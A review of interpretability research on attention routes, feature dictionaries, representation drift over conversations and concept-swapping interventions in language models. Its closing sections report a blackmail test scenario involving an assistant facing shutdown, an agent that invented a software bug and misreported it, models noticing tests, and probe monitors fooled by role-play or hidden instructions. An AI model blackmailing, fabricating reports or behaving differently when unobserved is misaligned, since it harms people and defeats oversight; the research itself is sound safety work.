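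Finding those heads is difficult because information can take so many routes between two features. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any of the 16 heads at each layer or stay in the residual stream. If the features are ten layers apart, those 17 options per layer give 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion. The attribution graph adds them all up into a single number for the link. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, and that cross-layer transcoders do not avoid this.

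That count ignores the positions in between. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, count these separately, treating all heads in a layer as one. In a model with L layers, the number of routes from a token d positions back is

N = (d + L − 1)! / (d! (L − 1)!)

In a network with three layers, information from a token two positions back can take 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 routes. In three, it moves both positions in a single layer, and in the other three it moves one position in each of two layers. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

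Most of these routes carry almost nothing. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) follows only the links with the most attention in OLMo 1B, a small open model, and keeps the routes that on their own place the correct answer among the 100 most likely tokens. This leaves on the order of a thousand routes per token, which a person could hardly read through even though a computer can list them easily.

Adding up every route can also be misleading. Jin and colleagues compared several ways of estimating how much each token influences an answer, using 576 prompts and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. They measured the actual influence by replacing the token with another of the same kind and recording how the model's preference for the answer changed.

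One established method, attention flow, calculates how much attention could flow from a token to the answer along all routes combined. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens in exactly the order they appeared in the prompt, with the first token highest. Earlier tokens have more routes to the end, so the method mostly measured position.

RIFT uses only the shortest route. A move between two positions has a length of 2 divided by the attention weight averaged over heads, and staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer. A move with a weight of 0.5 has a length of 4, and one with a weight of 0.02 has a length of 100, so a single low-weight move rules out a route. RIFT's rank correlation with the measured influence of each token was between 0.52 and 0.68, while attention flow and the other two standard baselines never exceeded 0.37. The measured influence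 is the average effect of replacing the token in two ways, and the two effects had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 77 to 96% as high. But Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that the best attainable correlation with the average is 0.86 to 0.91, so RIFT leaves room for improvement.

For the token containing the answer, the best route was a single jump to the end of the prompt in 94 to 100% of cases. This is probably because the model had to find a letter or word that was already in the text, and no prompt was longer than 307 tokens. In the Alice example, by contrast, "hospital" is not in the text, and other tokens carry the occupation on the way. RIFT also uses only attention weights, so it cannot show what a head copied. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that the best route works so well because content travels through a few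 strong links.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) keeps more detail. An earlier head's output can affect a later head through the later head's query, key or value. In the Alice example, step 1 affects step 2 through the key, and step 2 affects step 3 through the value. The paper's method, UNPACK, divides the score of the model's answer among the heads and MLPs that produced it. It then divides each share among earlier components, and so on back to the input tokens, dropping any route whose share becomes too small. It needs only one run of the original model and no transcoder.

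On 100 prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", UNPACK gave "Alice" the most credit in 97% of cases for GPT-2 Small. It also recovered the three known connections between groups of heads in this task, including whether each one runs through the query, key or value. But Chen and colleagues had to choose the rules for dividing the credit, and they compare six versions. In the versions that follow the query, key and value together, each receives a third. A route's share of the credit may not equal the effect of blocking that route.

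### When other heads make up the difference

Measuring a route's effect by blocking it can be misleading, because the rest of the model may respond. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation. The paper also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less after a head is disabled, the head will seem less important than it was.

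*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when one head is removed. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.7, the rest of the model has made up 1.3. The paper tested Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers.

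Researchers can limit this compensation by freezing the attention weights of the other heads, as Kamath and colleagues did with the Aunt Sally text. Freezing gives a cleaner measure of what the chosen heads contribute, but the frozen model cannot respond as the real one does.

Some heads that seem redundant do different things. Kissane and colleagues found that one of the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small mostly depends on longer matches, such as when the text reads "A B" and an earlier "A B" was followed by "C". They changed the first token of such matches in real text, so that only the second token still matched. That head's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's average was still 0.43. The other head can therefore replace this one in some texts but not in others.

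A model can also undo a change to its internal vectors by attending to the text again. Mazaheri (2026) tested this in *Gathered, Not Admitted* with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. The prompt contained a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages, a short passage in one of them, and a question about which symbol matched the passage. Mazaheri replaced the vectors at the last few tokens with those from a prompt whose passage was in another language, then used the J-lens to check whether the new language was still present in later layers.

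After a replacement in layer 33, the new language had disappeared by the later layers. About half of the effect survived for replacements in layer 36, and nearly all of it did from layer 39 on. The likeliest explanation is that later heads attended to the unchanged passage and restored the original language. Mazaheri favours this explanation but did not test it by hiding the passage after the replacement. The new vectors may instead have been incompatible with the rest of the computation. If the first explanation is right, changing one copy of a fact early on has little effect as long as the model can make another.

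### Three ways to cut the routes

Kamath and colleagues avoid the trillions of routes by placing features at every layer. Each link then runs from one layer to the next, so information passes through at most one head along it. Ten layers with 16 heads each require ten sets of 16 head loadings instead of 17¹⁰ products. Several heads in a layer can still share a link, and researchers still have to choose which chains of links to read. The team considered three ways of providing these features.

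Jermyn and colleagues developed the multi-token transcoder as a replacement for an attention layer. Each feature becomes active at one position, moves to others through a fixed mixture of the heads' attention weights, and adds a fixed direction where it arrives. The mixture can include negative weights, so a feature can count the current token positively and the previous one negatively.

These transcoders, with 100,000 features, were trained on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse, and its output changes sign at the reversal. Induction features mostly relied on known induction heads, often in nearly identical mixtures.

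These results bear on attention superposition, the possibility that a single function is spread across several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. In another test, an SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. They see this as significant evidence that some functions are spread across several layers.

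The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Those two layers were chosen because both contained clear induction heads, so each head may perform the whole function by itself, as with the Lorsa unit for "you". A shared dictionary could then need fewer features even if no function is split between the heads.

The other two options use SAEs, one on the output of each attention layer and the other on the residual stream after each layer. The table compares all three.

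| Features placed in the graph | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | Show both where a feature comes from and where it goes, with a fixed mixture of heads | Need whole texts for training; errors build up over layers |
| SAEs on attention outputs | Can be trained one position at a time; show the layer and position where attention acted | The heads behind a feature vary from prompt to prompt; errors build up over layers |
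| SAEs on the residual stream at every layer | Smaller overall errors | Links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for one prompt |

Errors build up across layers because a graph can trace influence only through features. If 90% of the influence at every layer passes through features and 10% through error terms, then 73% has passed only through features after three layers, and 35% after ten. The rest has passed through at least one error term, so no one can say what it represents.

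*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, the replacement score, which is the share of the input tokens' influence on the answer that never passes through an error term. The paper proposes a transcoder that divides a fixed number of active features among layers as needed. With 360 active features per token, the transcoder's replacement score averaged 0.04 higher over 100 prompts than that of a design that gives every layer the same number. This is a modest improvement, and the score does not measure whether the features are correct.

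Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream because the other two options produced graphs dominated by error terms. With this choice, an MLP between two features is no longer a simple sum, so a link through it may describe only a small change around one particular prompt. Jermyn and colleagues had tried adding attention-output SAEs to graphs with cross-layer transcoders. This helped less than they expected, because they could often guess the new features from the graph they already had. None of the three kinds of features explains by itself why a head attended where it did.

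### Heads that relay J-space content

Another approach is to look for heads that carry a particular kind of content, whatever the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies "broadcast heads", which specialise in copying J-space content between positions. Gurnee and colleagues selected these heads from the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, without using any task.

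The researchers measured how strongly each head's OV circuit passes on J-lens vectors compared with random directions (its gain), and whether a vector remains recognisable after copying. For instance, if the circuit receives the vector for "lightning", the output should resemble that vector more than the vector for any other word. A head had to do well on both measures, and the researchers kept the top 1% of heads in the layers where J-lens readouts are meaningful. The same procedure found no comparably distinct group of heads for several other sets of directions, including the J-lens vectors after a random rotation.

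To test what these heads do, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 report an injected concept. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they began its reply with a claim to have detected one. With no injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" at the tokens of the user's message, the model named lightning at that point in its reply and not before. Since they had added the vector only at the user's message, attention heads must have carried the concept from there to the reply.

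Setting the output of the broadcast heads to zero lowered the rate of such reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Doing the same to the same number of random heads from the same layers raised it slightly. Zeroing the broadcast heads also changed the J-lens readouts on ordinary text. In the layers with the largest effect, 67% of the top 25 words remained in the top 25, compared with 86% when the random heads were zeroed. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

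This is good evidence that a small group of heads matters for reporting concepts from earlier positions. Mazaheri points out that it is weaker evidence that the heads relay those concepts. A head can also attend to its own position and write there, and the researchers disabled the heads at every position, which removes this effect along with any relaying.

Mazaheri's experiments with the language of a passage come closer to separating them. Replacing the vectors in layer 39 made the new language appear in readouts a few layers later at least 17 times as strongly as replacing them in any earlier layer tested. Replacing only that layer's attention output had 85% of the effect of replacing the whole vector, and replacing its MLP output had the opposite effect. An attention head therefore seems to carry information about the language to the end of the prompt at about this depth, although the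 new language became prominent only on a measure that distinguishes well between the highest ranks.

The effect also depended on the task, and was about seven times less concentrated in layer 39 when the question was only whether the passage contained a question mark. Replacing vectors in the passage did not transfer the language at any part tested, so Mazaheri could identify the last step of the route but not where in the passage the information came from.

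Changes in the readout also poorly predicted changes in the answer. Replacing the whole layer-39 vector, the attention layer's output, or one head's output moved the J-lens readout by amounts within 12% of each other, but the effects on the model's preference for the new answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Replacing the whole vector made the model choose the new answer in 29 of 80 cases, replacing the attention output did so in one, and replacing the head's output did so in none.

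## How representations change over a long text or conversation

Researchers usually find a feature direction in short texts and then apply it to texts of any length. The J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes from sequences of 128 tokens, while a conversation with a chatbot can run to many thousands. If the reading along a direction changes during a conversation, the model's assessment of the same property may have changed, or the direction may have come to represent something else. To find out which, researchers have to test the direction at later points in conversations where they already know the correct assessment.

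*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a model's value along a direction during conversations. Higher values mean that the model is closer to its default assistant character. In conversations about philosophy or therapy, the value often fell over time or was low from the start. In coding conversations it generally stayed stable, and in writing tasks it occasionally began low and then rose. The simplest explanation for a falling value is that the model moved away from its default character while the direction kept its meaning, but establishing this requires an independent check.

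### Factual and false answers in a role-play

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, made such a check using questions with known answers. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Each question came once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe then learned to tell factual answers from false ones using the vector at the answer token. The result for a set of questions is the margin:

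margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" scores −2 and "Yes" scores 3, it subtracts 5.

A prompt of three short exchanges reversed the first version of this direction. The user said it was opposite day, and in scripted replies, the model answered two questions wrongly on purpose. Afterward, false answers to new science questions scored higher than factual ones. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. The probe may have learned to identify the answer the situation called for, which in ordinary text is the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the direction would separate factual from false answers with or without that prompt.

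They then tested the improved direction on two role-plays. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the team presented both as if it had. Afterwards, the direction still sorted general science questions roughly as before, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so false answers scored as factual. Gemma's own answers also changed, and the table shows how many were correct.

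| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness role-play | After the chakra role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The results on chakras are the easier ones to interpret, since people disagree about what a language model should say about its own consciousness.

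The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them, and a story about a conscious language model changed them much less than the role-play did. When Lampinen and colleagues added to the chakra conversation one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims, the readings moved much of the way back. They conclude that the model was playing a part and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

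This makes it harder to say whether the direction's meaning changed or only the values the model represents along it. The direction can't simply have flipped, because it still worked on general facts. It may always have stood for something like "correct according to the character who is speaking", in which case its meaning never changed. Or it may mean different things for different topics. The experiments don't decide between these explanations, but reading the direction as "factual" is a mistake under either one.

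The team tested only a few conversations and did not identify the mechanism. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, so the team could not run the role-play tests on it.

### Words that rearrange to fit a pattern

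A long text can also change how a model represents the relations between ordinary words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4-by-4 grid. They showed Llama 3.1 8B only a random walk on the grid, a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. They then averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components). Once the list was long enough, the plot looked like the grid.

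In another test, the words formed a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26.

To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar vectors:

energy = sum over neighbouring pairs of |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" form a line in that order, and each word's vector is a single number. With values of 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. With 0, 2 and 4, it is 4 + 4 = 8. An energy of zero would mean that all three words had the same vector, but in the experiments the vectors stayed distinct. As the list grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

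The days of the week gave a different result. When Park and colleagues arranged them in a ring in a shuffled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal order, and the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough text, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order. A readout that had learned the normal order would therefore have kept working but missed the order that the predictions followed.

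Park and colleagues argue that the model does more than repeat pairs of words, because its accuracy rose along a different curve than copying would produce. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, find that both processes probably run in parallel. They mixed walks from two graphs and found that the vectors represented both graphs at once, in subspaces at right angles. Transplanting vectors from late layers transferred the preference for one graph almost completely. Adding the difference between the two graphs' vectors moved predictions in the expected direction, while adding control vectors of the same length did not.

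*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that a model may not be able to apply the pattern to a new task even when the pattern is present in the vectors. It also finds that some models form a pattern early and then partly lose it as the text continues. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples help. In that study, the model reads a walk of 48 to 80 steps on a graph and then sees pairs of words that lie two steps apart on the graph.

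### Why a standard SAE can miss slow change

A standard SAE receives the vector at one token, without the vectors from earlier tokens. It can still detect slow-moving information, such as the topic of a text, because attention heads have already copied context into that vector. But its training does not specifically reward representing the topic at every token where it is present. If the SAE is limited to about 20 features per token, it will omit the topic wherever 20 other features reduce the reconstruction error more.

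According to *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), SAE training assumes that the concepts at one token are unrelated to those at the next, and that the typical number of concepts stays the same throughout a text. Training adds up a separate penalty for each token. Adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which is correct when the events are independent.

Neither assumption fits the models they examined. The vectors varied in more dimensions at later positions, and the vectors at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this would occur by chance, since 500 random vectors would account for about 22% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space, but the rest reflects real continuity across the text.

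Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for what individual SAE features leave behind. They measured how far the vector extends along a feature's direction when the feature is active, and again some tokens later:

persistence = (later value − average value) / (value when active − average value)

If the average is 1, the value when active is 5 and the value ten tokens later is 2, the persistence is 1/4. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, persistence fell more slowly in normal documents than in text made of sentences from different documents. The model was therefore still representing some of the earlier content along these directions, whether or not the SAE detected it.

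### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each vector into a part predictable from context and a part that is new. A single attention layer, trained for this purpose, estimates the predictable part from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE decomposes the rest. On stories, web pages and code, the two parts together reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's vectors about as well as ordinary SAEs.

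To test whether the split separates slow from fast information, the team divided the changes in the vectors over a text into slow and fast halves of equal energy. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. Three types of standard SAE scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half. In 50 stories with clearly separate events, the predictable part was also much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events.

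In a task like the one with the grid of words, the team used the predictable part to replace the model's representation of the last word with that of another word. The next prediction changed to fit the new position for 4 of 9 words, while the same edit failed with every other type of code they tried. However, the predictable part is not sparse, so it doesn't give a short list of active concepts, and getting such a list is the main reason for using an SAE.

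*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves a fifth of the autoencoder's features for high-level content. An extra training term rewards these features for being similar at adjacent tokens and different between texts. On Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard designs. The reserved features changed more smoothly from token to token, which is expected because training rewards this directly.

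Probes provide a more independent test. Using only a few features, they identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token belonged to, more accurately than probes using the other SAEs did, and they lost little accuracy on parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, different features became active in each, although some stayed active into the next text.

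Both methods fix in advance which part of the representation should be slow. Luo and colleagues instead let training choose a timescale for each feature. Every feature has a running state:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × current activity

With λ = 0.5, the state halves at each token after the feature becomes inactive. With λ = 0.999, the maximum they allow, halving takes about 690 tokens. Training gave most features a short timescale and a few a long one. A probe using only the slowest features predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one using features the team had picked with the help of the subject labels.

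Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average Qwen-2.5-7B's vectors over each conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, a reply from a collection of recorded chatbot conversations wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. For this reply, the turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while a standard SAE's features concerned only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate this contrast, so the examples don't show how often it occurs. Averaging also removes information about when something changed within a turn.

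All four methods use the same dictionary of directions throughout a text. They are better at detecting that a concept persists, fades or returns than at detecting that a direction has taken on a new meaning, as "factual" seemed to in the chakra conversation. None of them would by itself reveal such a change.

### Character drift in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to conversations in which the assistant gradually stops behaving like Claude. They took 12 transcripts written by a different model, each roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, and presented them to Sonnet 4.5 as its own. For comparison, they instructed Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, or told it that it was Claude.

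They read the vector at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, before the model began its reply. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked in the top ten there, both in the drifting transcripts and when the model was playing a character, but not when the prompt had identified the model as Claude. The word "disclaimer" occurred in none of the transcripts and "fiction" only rarely, so the readout was not repeating the text. Neither word ever ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts, which suggests that post-training is responsible.

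Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents itself as playing someone else. The result is also modest evidence that some directions keep their meaning in long texts, because "fictional" appeared in the expected conditions even though the lens came from much shorter sequences. However, the researchers compared kinds of conversation and didn't track the reading from the first turn to the last. They also didn't intervene in this test to see whether the two concepts affect what the model says next.

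### What this means for a monitor

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes used as safety monitors that look for high-stakes requests or deceptive intent, often with less compute than a classifier that reads the text. After the chakra conversation, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the model's statements scored as non-factual could miss false claims about chakras and raise an alarm when the model corrected them.

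To reveal the problem, the monitor has to be tested during the conversation on questions about the topic under discussion, because it still classified general facts correctly. More varied training data helps only with the variations someone has thought of, and the opposite-day examples did not prevent the reversal in the role-plays. Some newer probes average their scores over many tokens, which reduces noise but would not correct a reversed sign.

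Other failures are easier to fix. A monitor may miss an instruction that an attacker hid early in a long document because the signal fades before it matters. In a case study by Luo and colleagues, slow features kept such instructions detectable over long contexts, and changing those features changed a monitor's verdict. A reading like "fictional" could also be used as a warning that a factuality probe is operating outside the conditions it was trained on. This still needs to be tested on a single model, because the evidence for the warning comes from Claude and the evidence for the reversal comes from Gemma.

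Correcting the model along a fixed direction carries a similar risk. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer and intervened along it. This made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to say "No" after the chakra conversation. The intervention worked as usual after the consciousness conversation, so one that works in one long conversation may have a different effect in another.

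## What a change of focus shows about understanding

A monitor can detect that the concept "fictional" is active in the middle of a conversation, but this doesn't establish that the model acts on the concept or connects it correctly with the rest of the conversation. Someone who says that a model understands something may mean any of these three things, and each needs different evidence.

### Four claims about a concept

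A model can complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" through the concept "spider". The table lists four claims about that concept, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A readout can decode the concept | The readout finds it in new texts, and not in similar texts without it | "Spider" appears in the readout, though the prompt doesn't contain the word |
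| The model uses it | Changing the concept changes the answer in the way one would predict, and control changes do not | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs |
| The model can use it in many tasks | The same change has the right effect on different questions | The swap also changes answers about what the animal eats or where it lives |
| The model relates it correctly to other things | Changing only the relation changes the answer | In a story with a spider on the wall and an ant on the floor, exchanging their tags exchanges their places |

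If a readout changes from "spider" to "ant", this supports only the claim that the readout can decode both concepts. Claims that the network uses the concepts, or represents how they are related, need an intervention. Most of the relevant interventions come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. These experiments swap or remove concepts without changing how they are related, so they test whether the network uses the concepts much more than whether it represents their relations. The experiments on binding are better evidence about relations.

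### Swapping a step in the reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt about webs with "8". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered "6".

A swap changes two numbers. The team takes the part of the residual stream vector that lies in the plane of the two J-lens vectors and writes it as

c₁ v_spider + c₂ v_ant

They then swap c₁ and c₂ at every token position and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If c₁ was 4 and c₂ was 0.5, "spider" now has a strength of 0.5 and "ant" a strength of 4.

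Swaps can also change what a model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 adds "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already appears in the readout at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The model had changed "coming" to "morning" to suit a rhyme it had not yet written.

In a larger test, the team used 50 questions, each with one unspoken intermediate step, and picked each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice. This happened on 54% of the questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

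Such a swap could also succeed by directly replacing the answer, if the vector for "spider" partly overlaps with the one for "8" and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model works out the animal first. However, on some prompts that Nanda examined in Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate concept.

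Opus 4.5 also appears to solve an arithmetic prompt in separate steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it answers 49. The readout at the last token ranks 21 first about 71% of the way through the model, then 42 a little later, and 49 only in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with interventions that each number matters at the depth where it ranks first.

They also checked whether the result depended on swapping J-lens vectors. For each intermediate concept in 90 questions, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space component of the resulting vector typically explained only 10 to 15% of its variance, yet swapping that component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials. That fell to 6% when they held the relevant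 J-space coordinates fixed, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. The model may have answered without the intermediate concept, or it may have represented the concept along a direction that the J-lens vector only roughly matches.

### One swap and several questions

A model that has a general concept of France should be able to use it to answer more than one kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They made the same change each time, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

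This result is important because a shortcut from "France" to "Paris" could not produce it. Different parts of the model, each retrieving a different fact, must be able to read the same direction.

The result is much weaker for other concepts. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question per category and 12 swaps per kind. About 40% of the swaps (76 of 192) made the appropriate answer the model's first choice. When the team doubled the size of the change, 101 succeeded.

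Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between the first, which would limit what the J-space does, and the second, which would be a defect of the lens.

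Where the swaps succeed, they show that the model can look up several facts through one concept. But the test used only four short factual questions, so "many tasks" overstates its range. Explaining a joke about the French or planning a trip to Paris might depend on the concept in other ways.

### "Spanish" and the length of a line

Two of the team's experiments show how little one can conclude from the readout alone. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read eight short passages, each in a language that was obvious but never named. It then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks.

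For a Spanish passage, the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence in the middle of the passage, although the swap should have made French seem to be the main language.

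"Spanish" was equally prominent in every task, but swapping it had an effect in only some of them. This may be partly because of where the team made the swap. They did not change the vectors at the passage itself, so attention heads could still copy information about its language from there. But the heads could have done this in every task, and the model still followed the swapped word when it had to name the language or reason about it. Continuing the text evidently relies on other information. The experiment doesn't rule out that this includes "Spanish" at the passage's own tokens.

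Line length is the opposite case. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place while numbers were absent from the readout, and numbers came into focus when a question required them. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. The swap changed the answer from "46" to "65" when the question asked for the number of characters, and from "F" to "S" when it asked for the first letter of that number, but it did not move the line breaks.

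The unchanged line breaks show little by themselves, because the J-space held hardly any numbers to swap in that task. Their placement is more informative. They came at about the right column, so the model must have been using some measure of the line's length that the J-lens did not show. An auditor who concluded from the empty readout that the model wasn't keeping count would have been wrong.

A model's own account of what it is doing may have similar gaps. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention earlier work in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. Similarly, in people, a visual illusion can change what a person reports seeing without changing how they reach for the object. Dehaene and colleagues consider such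 gaps likely in models but not yet well documented.

### Removing what is in focus

Each swap tested one concept. To find out which abilities need the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, because removing it could have stopped the model from giving an answer it had already computed.

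They ran 14 tasks on Sonnet 4.5. Even with the widest range of layers modified, scores hardly changed on tasks such as answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a given passage, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and telling positive from negative reviews. Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions without options to choose from. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

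The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Without the J-space, most next-token predictions on ordinary text stayed roughly the same. The ones that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of a botanist after whom a species was named. The model still wrote a plausible continuation, but a more generic one. When it described a person who had just opened a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years, it kept to the subject and gave plenty of detail, but the description read more like a log of events than an account of an experience. Descriptions of the model's own experience changed in the same way, so the effect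 isn't specific to how a model describes itself.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between automatic tasks, which don't need the J-space, and flexible ones, which do. But they also suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make the division true whatever the results were. They admit that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need it. The exam questions show the difficulty, because many people would regard a good exam result as a sign of understanding, and the model still did well on them with the J-space removed.

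### Recognising a test

The same kind of intervention can show whether focus affects a model's behavior as well as the facts it gives. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that reads a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The test is whether the assistant will blackmail the executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens readout early in the prompt.

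Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the other runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

These results suggest that recognising the test helped keep the model from blackmail. However, J-lens directions make the model more likely to write the corresponding words, so removing them would reduce written statements about a test even if the model still represented the situation as one. The absence of those statements could then affect the rest of its reasoning. But the model also left the test unmentioned in 29% of the unmodified runs, or about 52, and none of those ended in blackmail, whereas about four would have at the rate seen after the removal. This is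 evidence that removing the directions did more than suppress a sentence, though it is modest because the runs come from only six prompts.

An experiment on honesty has a better control. The team tested Haiku 4.5 before and after the honesty training described earlier. Each version read 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The version then had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection in the trained model raised the score back to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so it did not make models less honest in general.

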